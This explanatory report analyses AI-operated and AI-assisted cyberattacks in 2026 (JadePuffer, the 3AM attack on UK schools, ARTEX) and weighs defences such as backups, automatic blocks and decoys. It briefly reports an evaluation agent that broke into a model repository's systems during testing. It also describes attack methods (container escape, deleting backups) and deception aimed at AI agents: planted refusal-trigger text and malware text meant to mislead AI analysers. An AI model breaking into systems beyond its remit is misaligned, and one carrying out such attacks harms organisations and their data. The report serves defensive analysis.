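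Baciu sorts attacks that involve AI into three types. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malicious program. In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, AI chooses commands, reads the results and adjusts. JadePuffer's June attack belongs to the last type. Baciu thought the attack on the schools fit no single type, because a person seemed to have shared the work.

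Bitdefender couldn't determine how the attacker got in. The first recorded activity was on 10 September, when the attacker took credentials from the schools' backup system. Over the next few days, the attacker used a stolen administrator account to run commands on other machines. On 14 September, the attacker created two secret administrator accounts, copied 40 files about the schools' finances and sent them out.

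The attacker then had to get from one school's network to the others. Each network had its own domain in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. The attacker set up "trusts" between these domains so that an account from one could log in to another. On 19 September, after trying to remove the security software, the attacker encrypted 37 machines. Ladner (2026), in *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien*, reports that the attacker also deleted backups of the machines' system settings.

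Nearly all of this relied on tools that come with Windows, and the few others were publicly available, except for the encryption program. Bitdefender was interested in the timing of the attacker's commands. On 13 September, the attacker ran a command, ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later, and changed one part of it 49 seconds after that. After another 47 seconds, the attacker rewrote the whole command for an older Windows tool.

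Over nine retries, the gap between attempts was 40 to 101 seconds, however much the command had changed. A person would normally need much longer to rewrite a command than to make a small change to it. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu takes this to mean that a person was choosing what to do next and a model was dealing with the failures.

| Work | Who probably did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
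| Choosing the next task | A person | Gaps of several minutes between tasks |
| Simpler commands earlier on 13 September | A person | Gaps of two to sixteen minutes |
| Correcting failed commands | A model | Gaps of 40 to 101 seconds, whatever the size of the change |
| Writing a request to the backup software | A model | A port and login method that don't match the maker's manual |
| Writing scripts | A model | Numbered revisions, output that labels itself and files confirming that a step had worked |
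| Linking the schools' domains | Probably a model, under a person's direction | Repetitive work that depends on reading errors and trying again |

The entry on the domains is the least certain, and Baciu calls it an interpretation rather than a finding. The mistaken request to the backup software is stronger evidence, because a person who didn't know the port would probably have looked it up, while a model writing from memory can produce a plausible wrong answer.

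These signs are stronger evidence that a model wrote many of the commands than that it ran them. Baciu concedes that a person may have been copying text back and forth, and 40 seconds is long enough for that, so Ladner goes too far in writing that only an agent could have read the errors and changed the settings so fast. Bitdefender never got access to the attacker's machine and can't say which model it was or where it ran. JadePuffer's gaps of 11 to 19 seconds leave less time for copying by hand, and Sysdig also had evidence from the text it had planted.

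*Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) gives a simpler account, in which a person picked the objectives and an agent carried them out, interpreted the output and retried. This reasonably summarises what Bitdefender thinks most likely.

Bitdefender thinks such a division of labour "makes economic sense for attackers" and expects more of it in 2027. Coker also quotes its view that the attackers already had all the skill and money the attack needed. Clark expects AI to enable attacks by people who couldn't have attacked anyone before, but in the schools it seems to have saved experienced criminals some tedious work. Both could happen, but the case is evidence only that AI helps experienced criminals.

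It also fits one of ZeroFox's predictions better than another. ZeroFox expected the next known ransomware campaign run by agents to come from an unknown or little-regarded group, but 3AM had been operating for more than three years. ZeroFox also expected established groups to give agents separate parts of an attack and keep people in charge, which is much closer to what Bitdefender found. An affiliate who works this way can use the group's tested encryption program and have a person negotiate the ransom, so JadePuffer's worst mistakes are easy to avoid. Coker doesn't say whether the schools paid.

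Another security company, Northwave, describes a case with similar traces in *How AI is changing the ransomware kill chain*. Its investigators found more than 50 scripts on a victim's machines, all created within a few hours. Many contained the names, addresses and passwords of the victim's systems, and several had comments about a "pentest". Northwave wondered why an attacker who wanted money would make so many custom scripts after reaching the objective by other means. Low cost may explain it, since an attacker who can get a script from a model for a few cents needs little reason to ask for one.

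### What do the late-2026 figures count?

Several organisations reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in the second half of 2026. They measured different things, and few of them gave numbers.

In August, Clark said Sysdig had counted more than 100 agentic threat actors. The count is an attempt to isolate AI's role, but he didn't say how many attacks these actors had carried out, over what period, or how his team told them apart. The count could be too low, because two operators using the same model may look like one, or too high, because one operator who changes models may look like two. Most of these attackers stop at stealing credentials, so the figure is not a count of ransomware groups.

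On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This evidence also separates AI-assisted attacks from others, at least in principle, and it comes from organisations in several sectors rather than from one company's decoys. However, Martin's article gives no number, and some of the rise may come from better recognition, because organisations that have just read about how an AI agent behaves are more likely to notice the same behaviour in their own logs.

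AI-assisted attacks can also increase without a rise in attacks overall, because criminals who used to work by hand may simply have switched to AI. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported the "unprecedented rise" as a forecast. It said that AI was helping to uncover far more flaws in software, but that experts hadn't yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

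The FBI's warning of 5 December covers campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide. The FBI names ARTEX as one example of a wider shift. The warning is specifically about AI, but ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI doesn't name victims or give a number of incidents, and that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA said earlier that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. CISA's statement is stronger evidence than a warning because the agency dealt with the attacks itself, but it is no more precise about how many there were.

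The FBI's November alert cites researchers who had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet early that month. ThreatRoundup, relying on The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), gives a total of 8,427 between June and late November. About 90% of those first appeared after the developer had removed the program from GitHub, so the removal didn't stop it spreading. But these are counts of installations, and some belong to researchers and to companies testing their own defences.

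Ransomware totals have the opposite weakness, because they measure ransomware but combine attacks by people, scripts and agents. NCC Group's count of attacks worldwide rose by 23% in the third quarter of 2026, according to THE Journal's *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3* (2026), but ransomware activity rose and fell by large amounts long before anyone used agents. None of these figures shows how many ransomware attacks agents carried out, which is the number needed to test Clark's forecast. The named cases are better evidence, and they show that criminals now use agents regularly, mostly for break-ins and theft, and that JadePuffer had at least one partial successor within three months.

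Incidents in which AI developers' or researchers' own agents attack outside systems during tests belong in a separate category from AI-run crime. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that broke into the internal systems of a major repository of AI models during a security evaluation, in an intrusion that lasted several days. The incident is evidence of what agents can do and how badly a test can go wrong. But no criminal was running the agent for money, so it doesn't show whether crime with agents is cheap, easy or profitable.

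### How well can a small model attack?

The cheapest agent would run on a model small enough for an ordinary computer. It would need no account, so no AI company could see what it was doing or cut it off. Researchers at the University of Virginia (You et al.) tested how close such a model comes to being useful in a remote access trojan, a program that gives an intruder control of someone else's machine. A person usually sends the trojan each command, and the researchers wanted to know whether a small model inside it could do this instead.

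The researchers gave the model control of an attacking machine on an isolated network, rather than building a trojan. The target was Metasploitable2, a system deliberately built with security holes for training. The model was an off-the-shelf version of Dolphin with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers gave it no extra training in hacking.

A control program scanned the target and gave the model a list of the target's services, with the most promising first. The model chose a command, and the control program checked it for common mistakes before running it. The program then returned the result to the model, which could try again a limited number of times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model got control of a command line on the target and could prove it, with no partial credit for gathering useful information.

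By that standard the model completed 10.9% of the tasks. It got full administrator access through some services without human help, but it also invented commands, misread output and repeated steps that had already failed. JadePuffer's agent was far better at avoiding such repetition, usually changing its approach after a single failure.

The result could understate or overstate what small models can do. The scoring was strict, and a model with special training might do much better. You et al. cite an earlier project, Hackphyr, in which a local model with 7 billion parameters, after such training, performed about as well as much larger commercial ones. But the target was full of known vulnerabilities, and the control program ranked the options and blocked many bad commands. A real network would be harder. The result suggests that in 2026 a small model without special training could run the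 agent loop but was too unreliable to carry out an attack like JadePuffer's.

That limit applies only to models at the bottom of the range. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, even though it contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". Criminals don't need the weakest or the strongest models. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks it has seen largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These models are much more capable than the one in the Virginia test and, by the estimate above, still cost very little.

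### Noisy attackers

Agents are also noisy, a weakness that a better model won't necessarily remove. Clark said on the podcast that an agent attempts far more things than any human attacker. Morin thinks this persistence helps defenders, since an intruder that tries hundreds of things will probably set off an alarm at some point.

Other investigators have also found attacks like this easy to detect. Ladner describes the retries in the 3AM attack as "loud". The NCSC finds that the attack programs now in use are easy to spot, and that some do little to hide their activity. The FBI says ARTEX may leave its own name in the requests it sends and the files it creates.

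AI agents are noisy partly because they are cheap to run. A person who has to type every command has a reason to think first, while an agent can try ten things for less than the price of a coffee. Many criminals have no reason to mind the noise. Clark pointed out that stealth matters most to states that want to stay inside a network for months, and much less to someone who steals credentials or leaves a ransom note within the hour.

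The NCSC warns that agents may become quieter if the people who build attack software start to care about stealth. Some developers may already have done so. Nearly every case described here was discovered because somebody noticed the agent or had set up a decoy to catch it, so these counts would not include a quiet agent in an ordinary company's network.

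## What would have stopped the attack?

The June victim could have stopped the attack on its database by blocking internet access to MySQL's administrator account. Updating Langflow, which experts recommended most often, would not have helped that organisation because the Langflow server apparently belonged to someone else.

The table follows both attacks from the break-in to the loss of data. Most of the controls are recommendations from Clark's first and second reports.

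| Link in the chain | Attack | Control | Why it breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in through Langflow | Both | Update Langflow and keep it off the open internet | The update puts a login in front of the flaw, and outsiders can't attack a server they can't reach |
| Keys in Langflow's environment | Both | Keep keys in a secrets manager, a separate service that gives each program only the keys it needs | An intruder finds fewer keys, and the owner can log every request for one |
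| MinIO's factory password | June | Change it | The agent could not have listed or read the stored files with a published password |
| Calls home, the connection to the database and the ENCFORGE download | Both | Let servers connect only to approved addresses | The first server could not have reached the attacker's machines or a stranger's database |
| MySQL administrator login | June | Accept it only from named internal addresses | A correct password is useless from anywhere else |
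| Nacos takeover | June | Update Nacos, replace the default signing key, close it to the internet and give it a limited MySQL account | This blocks the login bypass and forged tokens, but not an intruder who is already MySQL's administrator |
| Escape from the container | July | Keep Docker's control channel out of application containers | The agent could not have told Docker to open the host's disk |
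| Loss of data | Both | Keep offline or unchangeable backups, including of AI models | The owner can restore the data without the attacker's key |

### Which controls would have been enough alone?

Closing the administrator account to logins from the internet would probably have been enough in June, because the agent had the right password but connected from the internet. This measure would have failed only if the operator also had a way into the victim's internal network, which is possible if the password came from an earlier break-in there.

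In July, the agent targeted the Langflow server itself, so updating Langflow or taking it off the internet would have stopped the attack. Blocking access to Docker would have kept the agent inside the container, where it could still have stolen keys but could not have encrypted the host's files.

Good backups would have undone most of the damage from both attacks, though they would not have stopped either one. They are also the only control in the table that works no matter how the intruder gets in.

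The other controls would have helped less than their prominence in most security advice suggests. Blocking outgoing connections would not have interrupted the agent's work on the first server, because the agent got its results in Langflow's replies. The block would have stopped that server from reaching the database, but an operator with the password could have connected from another machine.

A secrets manager has a similar limit, because an intruder who controls Langflow can request any key that Langflow is allowed to use. It helps the owner most if those keys expire quickly and give access to only a few things.

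In its advice on the case, the law firm Mishcon de Reya tells companies to replace the default Nacos signing key. The June victim had already done that, and it didn't help. Clark's advice to restrict access to model files is sensible, but it would not have protected the files once the agent controlled the host, because an administrator can override file permissions.

### Backups that an intruder can't delete

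Backups would have helped only if the agent couldn't reach them. The first server stored backups in MinIO, which used its default password, so the agent could probably have deleted them too.

Human ransomware groups already look for backups. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes cases from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, in which attackers deleted backups from cloud storage. Kutscher recommends keeping backup systems separate from the company's main accounts and using immutable storage, where files cannot be changed or deleted before a set date.

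Backups are also safer if the backup server logs in to the database and fetches the data. If the database server sends the backups instead, it needs a password for the backup store, which an intruder on that server can steal.

The 1,342 Nacos settings would have been easy to back up, since they are text and take up little space. Models are much larger, but the owner needs to back them up only after each round of training. The training data needs a separate backup.

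### Half an hour to destroy a database

Morin told Microsoft's podcast that she and Clark went back over the timings after the first report and found that the agent had taken about 30 minutes to attack and destroy the database. That is fast, but human attackers can be fast too. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time in criminal intrusions, meaning the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised system to another, at 29 minutes in 2025, and the shortest at 27 seconds.

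CrowdStrike's half-hour is breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the move to another system. Sysdig's half-hour covers what the agent did on the database server after that move. Nobody has published JadePuffer's breakout time, or an average for how long human attackers take to destroy a database once they have access.

Other figures also show that attackers don't need AI to move quickly. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike recorded, the attacker began taking data within four minutes, according to Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*. Kutscher reports that when one criminal group breaks in and hands over to another, the median delay fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. (This kind of hand-over appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's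 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.)

In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. Fourteen days is about 670 times as long as the attack on the database took. Long espionage campaigns raise the median, and it measures detection rather than response. But a person could have spent a whole day on the June attack and still finished before a typical victim noticed, so most organisations would gain more from better detection than from a faster response.

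Morin thinks half an hour is long enough to save at least some of the data if the right alarms are in place. An alarm could have alerted the database's owner before the agent encrypted anything. During its eight-minute search for a way out of the container, the agent made MySQL try to read Docker's control channel, which a database has no ordinary reason to do.

To catch such behaviour, Clark recommends runtime detection, which monitors programs as they run. Sysdig sells a product that does this. The advice is reasonable, but the company hasn't published a test of whether its product would have caught the June attack in time. An alarm would also have made no difference if nobody was there to respond.

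### What to automate, and what mistakes cost

Even a good alarm may leave little time. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, let ten AI models attack a test cloud account 951 times. Tracebit's *ai agents vs canaries* reports that in 95.9% of runs the decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded, with a median lead of eight minutes. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, calls that "uncomfortably short" for a team that has to notice an attack, understand it and contain it.

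Some decisions therefore have to be automatic. The best candidates are actions that would be useless ten minutes later and are easy to undo:

- refusing an application's request to create a container
- blocking a server's connection to an unfamiliar address
- cutting off anyone who uses a decoy password
- pausing a database session that starts to delete whole databases

Staff can still decide whether to shut down a production system, replace every password or tell customers. Those decisions are hard to reverse, and a temporary block gives staff time to make them.

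In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested an automatic block on a small cloud system. When an attacker logged in to a decoy service, the system cut off the attacker's access to the real service within about 0.3 seconds. Another client still completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single run, but it shows that the technical delay can be very short.

Decoys can also lock out legitimate AI agents. In another test, Ghifiardi gave such an agent the correct key to a service, but it found and used a decoy key that looked like a leak, and lost its access. The usual assumption that only intruders touch decoys may therefore be wrong in companies that run their own AI agents. Ghifiardi recommends reversible penalties, such as the 15-minute block in his experiments.

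The harm from false blocks depends on how often a rule is wrong and what it interrupts. Suppose a company's programs make 100,000 database connections a day and a rule wrongly blocks one in 10,000. It would block ten legitimate connections a day, while a real attack might come once a year. Staff might tolerate this if it only delayed a nightly report, but they would soon switch the rule off if it stopped customers from paying. Rules that block things that should never happen, such as Langflow creating a container, are much safer to automate.

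Attackers might also trigger a block on purpose to shut out a legitimate user. Ghifiardi's system rejected forged, repeated and outdated alerts for this reason. Blocking by internet address is still risky because many users can share an address.

Mishcon de Reya argues that human analysts alone will probably be too slow and that companies will need AI-assisted detection and automated containment. Automation is useful, but all four actions above can run on fixed rules without AI.

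### Reading the agent's comments

Clark suggests that defenders work out what an agent is trying to do from the comments in its code. They would need to record the code arriving at a server, decode it, and search it for suspicious phrases or have a language model summarise it. An analyst who saw a comment about which valuable databases to delete would know immediately that the intruder was not just looking around.

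No published test shows how many attacks this would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. Legitimate coding assistants also write many comments, so comments alone don't indicate an attack. Comments can also be wrong, as the agent's unsupported claim about a backup shows.

JadePuffer made its code harder to inspect by encoding it and, in July, by sending one script a line at a time. A defender who decodes and reassembles the code can still read the comments. But an operator could tell the agent to leave the comments out, or remove them automatically before sending the code, and the attack would work just as well.

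When a defender has a language model read the code, the attacker can try to mislead the model. Cox mentions a 2025 case in which malware contained text meant to persuade AI tools that it was harmless. The code's comments are therefore most useful for deciding which alarms to deal with first.

### Decoys and planted text

AI agents readily fall for traps. Horizon3's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), based on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, compares 21 AI models with 47 human security testers. The models chose to attack traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the humans. Even when a model had identified something as a trap in its reasoning, it attacked it 73% of the time. However, these were responses to written scenarios, where falling for a trap had no consequences.

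A decoy file with a tempting name would probably have revealed JadePuffer's agent, but a decoy protects its owner only if the owner can act on the alarm. It seems likely that the first server was a decoy run by Sysdig. If so, it revealed the agent, but another organisation still lost its database.

Researchers have therefore tried to make decoys that stop attacks as well as reveal them. Ghifiardi let a small model attack a service that leaked a real key. He then repeated the test twice, once with the leak closed and once with the real key replaced by a fake one that triggered a block.

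Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, used AI to plan decoys for web applications. When a visitor interacted with a decoy or sent recognisable attack code to a likely weak spot, their system redirected the visitor to an isolated copy of the application. They tested it against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, the attack program that the FBI has warned about.

Tracebit tried two other methods. In *Context Bombs* (2026), it hid text about subjects that AI models refuse to discuss, such as dangerous biology, in a decoy password store so that an attacking model would stop working. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), it set nine traps that waste an agent's time or mislead it, including a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys.

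| Experiment | What counts as success for the attacker | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghifiardi, leak closed | Stealing the records | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ghifiardi, leak replaced by a fake key | Stealing the records | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Roh and colleagues, Opus 4.8 | Compromising the real application | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Roh and colleagues, ARTEX | Compromising the real application | 20 of 40 | None in 31 valid runs |
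| Roh and colleagues, ARTEX on new applications | Compromising the real application | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tracebit, text that triggers refusals | Becoming administrator | 57% | 5% |
| Tracebit, nine traps together | Reaching at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |

In Ghifiardi's experiment, closing the leak prevented every theft without any decoy, which is the best evidence here for ordinary repairs. The fake key added a way to detect the attacker, and the system cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The experiment was small and used a weak model, so it doesn't show that decoys never prevent theft.

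Where a decoy is placed also matters. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the real leak, but the agent ignored them and took the records in six requests. Roh and colleagues cite another system, AgentTrap, that left the real weakness accessible and reduced successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

Their own method doesn't depend on the agent preferring the bait. In about half of ARTEX's runs against it, the attack worked on the copy rather than the real system. Langflow's flaw would be difficult to handle this way. A single request was enough to run code, so the system would have had to recognise that request as an attack. An attacker who returned under a different identity would also be treated as an ordinary visitor again.

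### How attackers could adapt

Attackers can teach their agents what common decoys look like. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that agents given this information identified 97% of decoy systems, compared with 19% without it. This weakens earlier results such as those in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2025), where traps protected all 11 test machines. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that such tests used attackers that hadn't been specifically prepared for deception.

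Most agents still attack traps they recognise, but an operator could add a rule that makes them stay away. Pasquini and colleagues mention researchers who already let their attack agents skip suspected decoys.

An attacker who makes an agent generally suspicious may cause it to miss targets. In one of Tracebit's tests, the fake security report alone cut successful runs by four models from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40, and some agents gave up on targets they could have attacked. Cox also reports that agents did less damage after being warned that they might be deceived. An attacker would do better to describe particular decoys to the agent than to tell it to trust nothing.

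Text that triggers refusals has a more obvious weakness, because an operator can use a model retrained to refuse less. Tracebit had not tested any such models. Nobody has publicly identified JadePuffer's model, so we can't tell whether such text would have stopped the attack. The text can also stop a company's own AI tools, so Tracebit suggests choosing subjects that trigger refusals only in models the company doesn't use.

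Better models are harder to fool. With all nine of Tracebit's traps in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs. But its runs lasted 81 minutes on average instead of 9, so the traps might still give defenders time to respond.

### Are the basics enough?

Scholes concludes in an article for Expel that "the fundamentals still matter", but doesn't list them. Morin said on a podcast that the lessons of JadePuffer are "basic security hygiene", meaning installing updates, changing default passwords and regularly replacing credentials. Clark said on the same podcast that patching only critical flaws is "not enough", because an agent can combine a minor flaw with a low-level password to gain wider access.

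The June attack supports Morin's view. None of the controls that would have stopped it is new. The Langflow flaw was critical, and CISA's deadline for US federal agencies to fix it had long passed.

The attack also supports Clark's conclusion, but for a different reason than he gives. A company that had patched every critical flaw could still have lost its database, because the agent logged in as administrator and didn't need to combine minor flaws. Evidence that agents combine minor flaws comes from later cases, such as those behind the FBI's warnings.

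Clark advises companies to start by fully securing whatever they expose to the internet. This is also a basic measure, so he and Morin disagree less than their remarks suggest. They differ mainly over whether a company can safely leave lesser flaws for later, as companies commonly do because few have time to fix everything.

Patching also cannot protect a company before a fix exists. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a fix was available. Keeping a system off the internet can protect it during that time. Even so, he found that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 resulted from basic human and organisational failures.

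The UK's NCSC takes a position between the two. Martin says the agency believes AI has not made established security practices obsolete, but gives organisations that neglect them less room for error. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit.

The NCSC made its advice more urgent on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, it now wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. Many will find that difficult, since hundreds of Langflow servers still lacked fixes in August.

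Basic security measures would have been enough to stop JadePuffer, but they are hard to apply to every machine. Morin pointed out that some default passwords stay in place for more than four years because companies don't know everything they own. She recommends an inventory of all systems that includes what each one connects to and can access. The June victim could have used one to find its open administrator account without knowing anything about AI attackers.
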